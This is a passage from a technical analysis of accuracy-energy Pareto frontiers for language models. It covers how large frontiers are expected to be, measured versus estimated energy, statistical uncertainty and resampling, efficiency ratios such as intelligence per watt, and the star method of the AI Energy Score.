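But a short calculation shows that frontiers are usually small anyway. Suppose that accuracy and energy have nothing to do with each other, and sort the models by energy, lowest first. The first model is always on the frontier. The second is on it if it is more accurate than the first, which has a probability of 1/2. The third has to be the most accurate of three, with a probability of 1/3, and so on. For n models, the expected number on the frontier is

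1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This gives 4.3 for 39 models. The published counts are close to what the formula predicts:

| Test | Models | On the frontier | Expected if accuracy and energy were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions | 13 | 4 | 3.2 |
| German summarisation | 39 | 6 | 4.3 |
| German question answering | 39 | 4 | 4.3 |
| German topic extraction | 39 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Code completion, Python | 24 | 3 | 3.8 |
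| Code completion, Java | 24 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Code completion, Rust | 24 | 2 | 3.8 |

The number of excluded models is not very informative on its own. If accuracy always rose with energy, every model would be on the frontier. The counts suggest that energy and accuracy are weakly linked within these sets.

The energy a user could save by moving to the frontier is more informative, and it can be large. In the *HoliBench* summarisation test, configurations with similar accuracy differed by up to 12 times in energy use. In the Vals index, Qwen3.8 Max would use 1.8 million Wh, about 13 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored higher. Flash came second overall, so it dominates seven of the 16 models, which is every model that used more energy except Kimi K3.

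Some models are off the frontier because they generate more text than they need. The German test included seven reasoning models, and on average half of their output was reasoning. One of them, Qwen3-4B, used 14.3 times as much energy as Gemma2-2B, a non-reasoning model of similar size. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used the most energy in all three tasks and is on none of the frontiers. In *HoliBench*, a reasoning model wrote several hundred tokens before giving a one-word label and used about ten times as much energy as other models of its size.

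Numerical precision is another factor, but the evidence on it conflicts. Most of the frontier models in the code-completion study are compressed to 4-bit or 8-bit parameters. They were often almost as accurate as the 16-bit versions and used much less energy. In a regression that controlled for model size and text length, 16-bit models used about 22 Wh more than 4-bit models on fill-in tasks in one language. In the test described below, where models read long passages of code and write only a line, the difference was 3 Wh.

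*HoliBench* found the opposite on the A5000, a professional GPU, where 4-bit compression slowed down every model tested. Compression made Qwen3-4B run 54% faster on a consumer GPU, the RTX 3070, but 48% slower on the A5000. Since energy rose in proportion to running time on each device, the compressed models probably used more energy on the A5000 too. *HoliBench* attributes the difference to the compression software, which has fast code for consumer GPUs but not for professional ones. Alizadeh and colleagues found that compressed models do well with a different program, Ollama, on an A100, so other set-ups need their own tests.

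### Frontiers change with the task

The three German frontiers contain eight different models between them. Two small Google models, Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B, are on all three, and the other six are on only one each:

| Task | Models on the frontier, from lowest to highest energy |
| --- | --- |
| Summarisation | Teuken-7B, Gemma2-2B, EuroLLM-9B, Gemma2-9B, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 3 |
| Question answering | Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B, GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral Large 2.1 |
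| Topic extraction | Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B |

The extra energy needed for the best result also varies by task. For question answering, Mistral Large 2.1 scored 0.704 and used 1.86 Wh per query, 7.9 times as much energy as Gemma2-9B, which scored 0.693. For topic extraction, Gemma2-9B was the best model and used only 1.3 times as much energy as Gemma2-2B. The 27-fold ratio for summarisation is the most extreme of the three, so quoting it alone gives a misleading impression of the benchmark.

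Some of the changes in rank have little to do with how capable a model is. Mistral Large 2.1 ranked first in question answering but 28th in topic extraction, where the instructions asked for a short list of keywords and its output was 21 times as long as it should have been. Across all 39 models, the correlation between excess length and score in that task was −0.88. When a model ignores the requested format, the extra text lowers its score and raises its energy use, though a better prompt might fix both problems.

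Averaging over the tasks hides these differences. The frontier for the overall score consists of Teuken-7B, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and GPT-4o mini. Mistral Large 3 isn't on it because GPT-4o mini has the highest average, 0.699, and uses far less energy than Mistral Large 3. Gemma2-9B scores 0.696 and uses about a third less energy than GPT-4o mini. A ministry that mostly needs summaries would therefore face quite different trade-offs from one that needs a mix of tasks.

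The best model for one programming language can do poorly in another. Alizadeh and colleagues describe their frontiers as fairly stable because mostly the same model families appear in each language. The exception is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which solved 88% of the Python tasks, more than any other model, but only 30% of the Java tasks and 41% of the Rust tasks. Someone who chose it from the Python frontier and then used it for Java would use more energy than with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and get worse results.

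In their other test, the model predicts the next line of a program after reading 2,000 to 32,000 tokens of code from the same project, and is scored on how closely its text matches the real line. The ranking differs again. With 2,000 tokens of Python, CodeGemma-7B was the most accurate of the 15 full-precision models listed, although DeepSeek-Coder-V2 dominates it on the fill-in tasks in all three languages. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is off the frontier in the next-line test because Gemma-2B matched the real lines slightly better with less energy. Each test used a different variant of these models, which may explain part of the change.

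More context raised energy use without reliably improving the predictions. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the energy per generated token in Python rose from 1.11 J with 2,000 tokens of context to 2.00 J with 32,000, while the model's similarity score fell from 41 to 35. The problems differ somewhat between context lengths, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a frontier measured with short prompts can't replace one measured with long prompts.

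### Measured and estimated energy

The studies obtained their energy figures in different ways:

| Study | Models | Source of the energy figure | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia | 95 | Estimated from rated power and hours | Training |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 | Measured | GPU during inference |
| Santosh and colleagues | Several families of image classifier | Measured, then converted to carbon | Training and inference |
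| Dalerci and colleagues | 39 | Estimated from model size and output tokens | Inference |
| *HoliBench*, summarisation | 15 configurations | Measured, minus idle power | GPU during inference |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | 25 | Measured, minus idle power | GPU during inference |
| Fowler and colleagues | 16 | Estimated from model size and output tokens | Inference |

The two largest increases in energy use at the top of an LLM frontier, 27-fold and 12-fold, are estimates. The measured evidence for diminishing returns comes mainly from image models, with support from the small summarisation test in *HoliBench*.

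Dalerci and colleagues checked their energy estimates against measurements for 31 runs of four open models. The median ratio of measured to estimated energy was 0.9, but individual ratios ranged from 0.3 to 9.1. Some of the spread comes from hardware, because EcoLogits assumes an A100-class GPU and some runs used a smaller T4, which draws less power.

The largest errors arise instead because EcoLogits counts only the tokens a model writes and ignores the energy it uses to read its input. The three worst underestimates, by factors of 1.9 to 9.1, were all for topic extraction from documents of about 19,000 words, where the model wrote around 42 tokens. The topic-extraction frontier is therefore the least reliable of the three. For summaries of the same documents, where the models write much more, the estimates were close to the measurements.

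This weakness probably affects the Vals figures more. An AI agent typically rereads its instructions, files and earlier results at every step, so it reads far more than it writes, and the estimates by Fowler and colleagues exclude input. In the next-line test of the code-completion measurements, generating one token used about as much energy as reading 121. At that rate, an agent that read 121 tokens for every token it wrote would use twice the estimated energy. This is only a rough indication, because the ratio comes from small models on one GPU and services can reuse some of the work of reading. If all 16 models read about the same number of tokens per token written, the ranking might still hold, but a model that takes many short steps would look more efficient than it is.

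Energy estimates based on operation counts can be far too low. Yang and colleagues recalculated the energy of their image models using a method from earlier research that divides the number of operations by the GPU's rated speed and multiplies by its maximum power. The estimates averaged about a third of the measured energy, and in some cases were nearly as little as a fortieth. GPUs rarely reach their rated speed, so real runs take much longer than the method assumes.

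The choice of which energy to count can change which models are on the frontier. Alizadeh and colleagues subtracted the 46.8 W that their GPU draws when idle. In Python, this puts DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on the frontier with 30.98 Wh, just below Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with 31.16 Wh. But DeepSeek took 583 seconds to finish the tasks and Qwen took 493. Adding the idle power back gives 38.6 Wh for DeepSeek and 37.6 Wh for Qwen, so Qwen dominates DeepSeek and the frontier shrinks from three models to two. Subtracting idle power makes sense for a computer that would be on anyway, but not for a GPU rented only for the job.

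The software that runs the models can also change their order. In the image study, switching from PyTorch to TensorRT cut energy by a factor of about four on average, but the order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two on the same GPU. Between the two GPUs, with TensorRT on both, the correlation was 0.99, the same as in Yang and Armour's tests of LLMs on different machines. The compression results from *HoliBench* include exceptions to this pattern.

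### Price as a substitute for energy

Customers of commercial AI services see a price per token but no energy figure. Fowler and colleagues conclude that price is a poor guide to energy use. Their main example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is nearly 15 times cheaper per output token than Kimi K3 but has, they write, roughly the same environmental footprint.

Their own table doesn't quite support the claim that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 use "roughly the same" energy. It lists two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 460,000 and 869,000 Wh for the full index, and Kimi K3 at 1.7 million Wh, so DeepSeek uses about a quarter to half as much energy. The example still works in a weaker form, since a customer who inferred a 15-fold energy saving from the price would overestimate it by a factor of four to eight.

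Part of the mismatch comes from comparing price per token with energy per task, since cheaper models can need more tokens to finish the same job. Comparing cost per task corrects for this and reduces the mismatch, but DeepSeek's cost is still about six times lower, while the difference in energy is two- to fourfold. Fowler and colleagues suggest that market competition explains some of the rest, because providers may sell tokens at a steep discount to win customers. Prices also have to cover hardware, staff and profit, which need not rise in proportion to electricity use.

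In this example, the cheaper model does use less energy, but the price gap doesn't reflect the size of the energy gap. The comparison also relies on estimated energy use, so errors in the estimates would distort it, although the prices are real. Price would be most useful as a guide for closed models, whose energy use outsiders can't measure, but Fowler and colleagues had to leave those out because the companies don't publish the model sizes that EcoLogits needs. These data therefore don't show whether a closed model with a low price also uses little energy.

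## How certain a frontier is

The accuracy and energy figures behind a frontier contain errors, so where two models are close, a second test could put a different one on the frontier. A plotted frontier still looks exact because every model is either on it or off it.

### Errors in accuracy

In the medical test, Llama-3.1-8B dominates Qwen3-4B by only one point of accuracy and 2 Wh. Sudhi and colleagues report errors of ±2.93 and ±3.08 points for the two accuracies.

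The printed errors are too large. A score's standard error is its typical distance from what the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Qwen3-4B got 75.8% of 500 PubMedQA questions right, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The error beside each overall average is the root-mean-square of the errors on the individual tests, so it describes a typical single test. The overall accuracy averages nine scores (six from MMLU and three others), whose errors partly cancel. Its standard error is therefore about one point, a third of the three points quoted so far.

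Even so, the 1.0-point gap between the two models is too small to trust, because the standard error of their difference is √(1.03² + 0.98²) = 1.4 points. If the measured accuracies were exactly right, a new set of questions would still put Qwen3-4B ahead about 23% of the time. Separating the models with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) would take roughly 17,000 questions. Comparing the models question by question would require fewer, because some of the luck in which questions come up affects both models equally.

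Dalerci and colleagues are unusual in publishing intervals for their scores. In German question answering, Mistral Large 2.1 is on the frontier because it scored 0.704, against 0.703 for GPT-OSS-120B, which uses less energy. But the typical 95% interval is 0.028 wide, and the intervals of 15 other models overlap with that of Mistral Large 2.1. In summarisation, no other model's interval overlaps with that of Mistral Large 3, so its lead of 0.010 over GPT-4o mini is probably real, though Mistral Large 3 uses 27 times as much energy.

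### Errors in energy

*JouleShare* (2026), which studies how to divide a server's energy among the requests it handles together, measured the same groups of requests three times, and the results typically varied by about 1%. Qwen3-0.6B is on the medical frontier because it used about 1% less energy than Llama-3.2-3B. If each figure has a 1% error, repeating the measurements would reverse the order of the two models about 23% of the time.

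Energy measured in a single run can be much further off. Walser, Fadel Argerich and Fürst (2026), in *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document*, measured small models that extract names, dates and other fields from documents. They ran two of their configurations twice, and energy use differed between the two runs by 0.7% for one configuration and 8.8% for the other.

They also measured Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads page images, at different batch sizes. In single runs, its energy per page kept falling as the batch size rose to 60. When they averaged three runs, energy per page was lowest at a batch size of 20, at 11.2 milliwatt-hours (mWh), compared with 11.7 mWh at 60. The single runs at batch sizes of 40 and 60 had been 13–17% below the later averages.

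### Lucky results

Anyone who picks the best of many noisy results tends to pick a lucky one. Suppose that ten models all have a true accuracy of 70%, use different amounts of energy and answer 1,000 questions each. The true frontier is a single model, the one that uses the least energy. But each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 72.2%. The formula for unrelated accuracy and energy gives the expected size of the measured frontier:

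1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.9

A plot of the ten models would typically show about three on the frontier, with accuracy rising by a couple of points as energy increases, but this trade-off would be entirely due to noise.

*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) describes the same effect in simulations. Repeated measurements of one frontier setting formed a cloud of results, and the original frontier point was an outlier at its edge. At higher noise levels, the frontiers still looked reasonable but couldn't be reproduced by measuring the same settings again.

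The simplest remedy is to test the frontier models again, on new questions where possible, and publish the second result. Another is to build the frontier from cautious estimates. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026), which covers choosing models for roles in a team of AI agents, subtracts one standard deviation from each estimated quality and adds one standard deviation to each estimated cost. Applied to the ten models, this rule would deduct 1.4 points from a model's score if it was tested on 1,000 questions and 4.6 points if it was tested on 100. The deduction is larger for small tests because luck affects their scores more. The method still doesn't guarantee that every recommended option is close to the true frontier.

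### Different documents, different frontiers

Better measurement doesn't help if the test resembles the wrong task. Walser and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on 500 scanned registration forms, where the layout carries much of the meaning, and on 337 confidentiality agreements, which are nearly plain text. Some models read the page images directly. Others read text that a separate program, such as Tesseract or Docling, had extracted, and the energy figures include that program. These are the two frontiers:

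| Documents | Model and text extractor | Energy per page (mWh) | Answered fields correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forms | Qwen3-0.6B, Tesseract | 7.2 | 39.6 |
| Forms | Qwen3-VL-2B, page images | 7.9 | 65.1 |
| Forms | Qwen3-VL-4B, page images | 12.2 | 65.6 |
| Forms | NuExtract-2.0-4B, page images | 17.8 | 78.3 |
| Contracts | Qwen3-0.6B, Docling | 2.4 | 56.0 |
| Contracts | Qwen3-1.7B, Docling | 3.3 | 71.6 |
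| Contracts | Ministral-3-3B, Docling | 4.0 | 73.2 |
| Contracts | Qwen3-4B, Docling | 5.0 | 75.4 |
| Contracts | Ministral-3-3B, Tesseract | 6.9 | 75.9 |
| Contracts | Qwen3-4B, Tesseract | 7.9 | 76.9 |

The forms and contracts frontiers share no configurations. Image-reading models make up all but the lowest point on the forms frontier, but none of the points on the contracts frontier. NuExtract, the most accurate choice for forms, scored only 52.1% on the contracts and used 11.4 mWh. Five of the six configurations on the contracts frontier scored more than 19 points higher and used less energy.

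Some places on the frontier are uncertain. Qwen3-VL-4B is on the forms frontier because it scored half a point higher than Qwen3-VL-2B, but repeat runs of other configurations differed by 0.9 and 2.2 points. Image-reading and text-only models swap ranks between the forms and the contracts by a much larger margin. The cause is less clear because the contracts are also longer, averaging 5.9 pages against 1.8 for the forms.

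Averaging the two sets would hide the best option, which is to use a different configuration for each. With equal weights, the most accurate single configuration is Qwen3-4B with the text extractor DeepSeek-OCR 2, which gets 74.1% with 86 mWh per page. Using NuExtract for forms and Qwen3-4B with Tesseract for contracts gets 77.6% with 13 mWh. An organisation that can sort its documents by type therefore needs one frontier per task. An averaged frontier suits users who must run one model for everything, and its weights should match their mix of work.

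Walser and colleagues also had to decide which models were eligible for the frontier. Arctic-TILT had the highest score on the contracts, 92.4% with 11.8 mWh, but its developers had trained it on the same collection. Walser and colleagues therefore left it off the contracts frontier, which is reasonable for predicting performance on new documents. A reader who saw only the frontier wouldn't know about the exclusion.

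### Test conditions

When Yang and Armour ran the same configurations on four hardware platforms, the frontier's members differed by at most one model.

The limit on output length can change how models rank. Yang and Armour reran four reasoning configurations with caps between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. On the 2026 AIME problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last of the four at 32,000 tokens and first at 128,000. Some Qwen models scored lower with reasoning than without it. For the four with the biggest drops in score, the cap had cut off 25–62% of the answers.

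Batch size can also change how models compare on energy, because they stop benefiting from larger batches at different points. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Qwen 3 Coder was close to using its hardware fully at a batch size of about 512, while DeepSeek R1 was still gaining at the largest batch that fitted in memory. On the forms frontier, Walser and colleagues ran NuExtract one request at a time and the other models with a batch size of 10. Batching cut energy use by at least 38% for each of the eleven general-purpose models they tested. If it cut NuExtract's by 38%, from 17.8 to 11 mWh, NuExtract would dominate Qwen3-VL-4B.

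Estimates and proxies add their own errors. GPT-4o mini's place on the German summarisation frontier depends on a guess about its size. When Yang and Armour replaced measured energy with the number of generated tokens, only 10 of the 25 models on their energy frontiers remained on the new ones.

Frontiers are still useful, because many models are too far from the boundary for an error of a few per cent to put them on it. In Yang and Armour's main comparison, 61 of 82 configurations were off the frontier, and they typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as an alternative that scored at least as well. Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning scored 77.6 and used 27 times as much energy as Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning, which scored 79.5.

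### Resampling the frontier

With noisy measurements, as *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) points out, researchers can no longer compute the true frontier, even for the options they have tested. They can, however, work out how easily the measured one changes. Repeated runs come first, since a single energy figure gives no idea of its own error. It's better to alternate between models than to run each one several times in a row, so that chip temperature doesn't favour one of them. The bootstrap then uses the data to imitate new tests:

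1. Draw as many questions as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every model.
2. Draw from each model's repeated runs in the same way.
3. Recompute every model's accuracy and energy, and find the frontier.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each model is on the frontier.

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) compares ways of shortening the reasoning that LLMs write out, using frontiers that set the length of the reasoning against scores for safety and reliability. It recomputed these frontiers on 10,000 draws of the questions. The original frontier came back in 95.3% of the draws on FaithEval, but in only 30.8% on HarmBench, a safety test. The two methods on the original HarmBench frontier still stayed on it in 91.2% and 99.8% of the draws. The set changed so often because other methods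 close to the frontier sometimes joined it.

A bootstrap of the medical results would need each model's answer to each question. An approximation is possible if the errors are independent and normally distributed, with about one point of error in accuracy and 1% in energy:

| Model | Share of repeat tests with the model on the frontier |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B | over 99% |
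| Qwen3-0.6B | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% |
| The other six models | about 1% or less |

The same five models would make up the frontier again in only about 40% of the tests, although four of them are almost certain to stay on it. If the energy error were 5%, Qwen3-4B would be on the frontier in about 40% of the tests.

These percentages show how sensitive the frontier is to the draw of questions and runs. They are not the probability that a model belongs on it, because every draw starts from the measured scores, including any luck in them. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods* (2026), which resamples both questions and repeated answers, says its intervals don't extend to other models or kinds of task. Resampling questions also doesn't account for the choice of prompt or judge. When Dalerci and colleagues gave 15 models three versions of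 a prompt, some moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking. Their LLM judges also disagreed with each other two to four times as much as one judge disagreed with itself.

Some users care about the achievable accuracy and not about which model achieves it. For them, Watanabe draws the empirical attainment function, which gives the share of repeated runs whose frontier reaches a given point:

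attainment(b, t) = (runs in which best(b) ≥ t) / (all runs)

Here b is an energy budget, t is a target accuracy and best(b) is the height of the staircase. The points that at least half the runs reach form a kind of median frontier. On the medical frontier, the best accuracy within 50 Wh is 69.59%, but under the same assumptions about errors, about 39% of repeat tests would reach a target of 70%. *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024) uses attainment functions to show how much the frontiers for language-model designs vary between search runs. With only one set of data, a statistical model can estimate the probabilities, as in *Stochastic Multi-objective Optimization on a Budget* (2017) and *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024).

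### Tolerances

A simpler approach is to ignore differences that are too small to matter, using a tolerance called epsilon (ε). *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model* (2025) describes one version, which widens the frontier. The resulting set contains every frontier option and may also include options that would be on the frontier if they were better by ε on every measure.

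If the tolerance for the medical models is 2 points of accuracy and 5% of energy, Qwen3-4B counts as 70.56% accurate with an energy use of 38 Wh. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't dominate those values, so Qwen3-4B joins the wider set, which has eight of the 13 models. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, is six points less accurate than Llama-3.2-3B and joins only because the two use almost the same amount of energy. The wider set therefore contains the models that the test can't safely rule out, and some of them are still poor choices.

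Epsilon-dominance can also thin the frontier. Model A ε-dominates model B if A is at most ε worse on each measure, and a short list is good enough if every model left out is ε-dominated by at least one on the list. In German question answering, Gemma2-9B scored 0.693, so with a tolerance of 0.014, half the width of a typical interval, it can replace GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Large 2.1, which both use more energy. *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026), which uses such approximations in planning flood defences, notes that the right ε depends on the application. For models, it makes sense to set ε before looking at the results, so that it can't be chosen to favour a particular model.

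### Where to spend more tests

Further testing is most useful for models whose place on the frontier is uncertain, such as Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-3-270M is 16 points less accurate than a model that uses less energy, so testing it on another thousand questions would not put it on the frontier.

*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) applies this idea to arenas, where people see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The procedure compares each model with random opponents on each measure and uses its win rates as a proxy for its quality. Once the evidence is strong enough, it accepts the model onto the frontier or rejects it, and stops collecting comparisons for it. Each round roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons for every remaining model, which halves the error. The user sets the acceptable chance of a wrong frontier in advance.

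The procedure placed three models on the frontier when applied to existing votes on code, mathematics and instruction-following. It rejects a model only if another is strictly better on every measure, so it keeps models that tie on one. It has no energy measure, but the same principle would work for a plot of accuracy and energy.

### A checklist for frontier reports

A usable frontier report states:

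- every model and setting tested, including those off the frontier, and the reason for any exclusion
- the task, the number of questions, the output cap and the weights in any average, with a separate frontier for each task
- the unit of work, the equipment counted, the hardware, the software, the numerical precision and the batch size
- which energy figures are measurements and which are estimates, with any guessed model sizes
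- the figures before rounding, and the rule for ties
- the number of runs, and the error in both accuracy and energy
- how often each model stays on the frontier under resampling, and which sources of error the resampling leaves out
- any tolerance, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results

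## Energy ratios and star labels

A report that meets that whole checklist contains many numbers, but a buyer comparing forty models may want a single number. The simplest such scores divide accuracy by energy. The best-known label for AI models rates only their energy use, from one to five stars.

### Energy per correct answer

Dividing accuracy by energy requires no weights, and adding or removing a model doesn't change any other model's ratio. The model with the highest ratio is always on the Pareto frontier, because any model that dominated it would be at least as accurate, use no more energy and be strictly better on one of the two, and would therefore have a higher ratio.

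The ratio also has an exact meaning in one situation. Suppose that a user can recognise a wrong answer at no cost and asks again until the answer is right. Each attempt uses energy e and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. The expected number of attempts N is the first attempt plus, with probability 1 − p, the same process all over again:

N = 1 + (1 − p) × N, so N = 1 / p

expected energy per correct answer = e / p

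The model with the highest ratio of accuracy to energy uses the least energy per correct answer, which is energy divided by accuracy. On the medical test, Llama-3.2-1B would need about 29 Wh (12 / 0.4069) to produce as many correct answers as there are questions, while Qwen3-14B would need 103 Wh. This measure is most useful when wrong answers can be detected, which is nearly true of code with automatic tests and proofs that a computer can check.

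Neither condition holds for medical questions. Checking an answer takes effort, and if checking every answer in one run uses energy c, the expected energy becomes (e + c) / p. Llama-3.2-1B then has the lowest expected energy only when c is below about 8 Wh. Llama-3.2-3B is best from there to 90 Wh, Llama-3.1-8B up to 490 Wh, and Qwen3-14B beyond that. The last threshold is only 0.10 to 0.13 Wh per question, depending on which of the two published test sizes is right. Someone who reads each answer for 20 seconds on a 30 W laptop uses 0.17 Wh per question, so Qwen3-14B uses the least energy in total, even though it uses the most per run.

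Attempts aren't independent either. On most of the medical questions, the program takes the model's most probable option, so asking again would produce the same wrong answer. Even when a model's answers vary between attempts, some questions are harder than others. If a model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average accuracy is 50% and the formula gives two attempts per correct answer. The true average is (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) / 2 = 5.6 attempts.

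### Where accuracy starts

Without retries, the ratio is harder to defend. Gemma-3-270M got 24.89% of the medical questions right with 0.015 kWh, or 1,659 points per kWh. Qwen3-14B, the most accurate model, got 74.73% right and scored 971 points per kWh. According to Sudhi and colleagues' dataset list, most of the questions have four options and those in PubMedQA have three, so guessing would get just under 26%. Gemma-3-270M therefore has a higher ratio than Qwen3-14B even though its answers are no better than guesses. A program that picked options at random would use almost no energy and have a higher ratio than every model in the table.

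An obvious repair is to subtract 25 points for guessing before dividing:

| Model | Points per kWh | Points above 25% per kWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3,391 | 1,308 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,767 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,831 | 1,173 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 1,659 | −7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1,187 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,151 | 734 |
| Qwen3-14B | 971 | 646 |

Counting accuracy from the guessing rate removes the absurd result for Gemma-3-270M, but it also changes the winner from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B. The guessing rate is a natural baseline, but not the only one. A clinic might consider any model below 50% accuracy worthless, and counting from 50% makes Llama-3.1-8B the winner.

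Which of the four frontier models has the highest ratio depends on the baseline from which accuracy is measured. It is Llama-3.2-1B for baselines below 16.5%, Llama-3.2-3B from 16.5% to 48.9%, Llama-3.1-8B from 48.9% to 64.6%, and Qwen3-14B above that. Choosing a baseline therefore also sets an exchange rate between accuracy and energy. People who publish a plain ratio have usually chosen a baseline of zero without saying so.

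Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, while energy use has no upper limit. With accuracy counted from zero, a model that answered every medical question correctly using 30 Wh would score 3,333 points per kWh, lower than Llama-3.2-1B, which gets most of them wrong.

Comparing percentage changes causes the same problem. Sudhi and colleagues report that accuracy rises by 64% from the smallest fine-tuned Qwen3 model to the largest, while energy use rises by 187%, and they call the improvement marginal by comparison. But to keep pace with energy use, accuracy would have to rise from 49.5% to 142%, which is impossible. Over the same range, the share of wrong answers falls from 50% to 19%, which most medical users would not consider marginal.

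### Intelligence per watt

Ratios can also track progress over time. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, a study they revised in August 2026, asked whether models running on local machines, such as laptops and desktops, could take over work from data centres. They use two main measures:

accuracy per watt = average accuracy / average power draw

accuracy per joule = average accuracy / average energy per query

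"Intelligence per Watt" divides a model's accuracy by the power it draws. The paper tested more than 20 local models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and about 38,500 exam questions. Each query ran ten times, and the chip handled one query at a time. Chat prompts have no single right answer, so a reply counted as accurate if an LLM judged it at least as good as the reply from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B.

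The main result compares each year's best local model and hardware. The power figures below are the published accuracy divided by the published accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model and hardware | Accuracy (%) | Average power (W) | Accuracy per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B, Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2 | 293 | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B, RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7 | 271 | 0.00180 |
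| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, Apple M4 Max | 71.3 | 171 | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, because accuracy rose 3.1-fold and power draw fell by a factor of 1.7. Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit the gain in accuracy to better models and the drop in power draw to better hardware. This split is rough, since the models and hardware changed together and a model can affect how much power a chip draws.

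Accuracy per joule rose much more, 18-fold, because newer chips also finish sooner. The study pairs this with the 5.3-fold rise, but a caption gives the period as 16 months, so the two increases may not cover the same time.

Dividing by power makes more sense in computer engineering, where "performance per watt" has long been a standard measure. Performance there is a rate, such as calculations per second. A watt is a joule per second, so the seconds cancel and the result is calculations per joule. Accuracy isn't a rate, so dividing it by watts ignores how long the model takes to answer, and therefore how much energy the answer uses.

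The study's results for two Qwen3 models on the same chip, an NVIDIA B200, show the difference:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 57.5 | 69.5 |
| Average power (W) | 253 | 253 |
| Energy per query (Wh) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00227 | 0.00275 |
| Accuracy per joule | 0.000087 | 0.000059 |

Qwen3-32B has 21% higher accuracy per watt than Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B has 47% higher accuracy per joule. All four Qwen3 models in the power comparison drew about 253 W on this chip, so ranking them by accuracy per watt gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The 32B and 8B models are a counterexample to Saad-Falcon and colleagues' statement that the rankings are the same whichever measure they use.

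When the B200 handled 64 queries at once instead of one, the energy per query for Qwen3-8B fell from 6,449 J to 548 J, while the chip's power draw rose from 255 W to 883 W. Dividing accuracy by power would make the batched set-up look 3.5 times worse, although it uses about a twelfth of the energy per query. Batching also changes how models rank on accuracy per joule: of the three that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested both ways, GPT-OSS-120B came last with one query at a time and first with 64.

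Dividing accuracy by watts favors low-power devices most. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a compressed Qwen3-4B drew 9.5 W and took 36.8 seconds per query. On an RTX 6000 Ada workstation card, it drew 220 W and took 2.5 seconds. The phone drew 23 times less power but used only 1.6 times less energy per query, 350 J against 550 J, and it was also less accurate. Its accuracy per joule was 1.3 times the card's. The published ratio for accuracy per watt is 6.6, but applying the definition of accuracy per watt to the published accuracy and power gives about 20.

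Power still matters to designers of phones and laptops, which can only get rid of so much heat, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues recommend the per-watt measure for such cases. Either ratio is a useful record of progress if its parts appear beside it, because the parts show where the improvement came from. They also show that the trend can't continue in the same way, because accuracy can rise from 71.3% by a factor of at most 1.4 on the same queries. Any further large gains will have to come from lower power or energy use. For choosing a model, the ratio is less useful than its two parts, since the choice between the two Qwen3 models depends on whether 12 more points of accuracy are worth another 1.5 Wh per query.

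### How the AI Energy Score awards stars

The AI Energy Score gives AI models stars for energy use, not accuracy. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) compares the stars to the energy ratings on household appliances. The project started in February 2025 with 166 models and ten tasks, including text generation, image classification and speech recognition. According to Fortune (2025), Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce lead the project.

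The AI Energy Score documentation describes the method:

1. Run each model on 1,000 queries for a task, ten times, on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and average the GPU's energy.
2. For text generation, sort the models into three classes by the memory they need. The smallest class holds models of up to about 20 billion parameters.
3. Find the lowest and highest energy among the models in the class, and divide the range between them into five equal bands.
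4. Give five stars to models in the lowest band, four to those in the next, and so on down to one.

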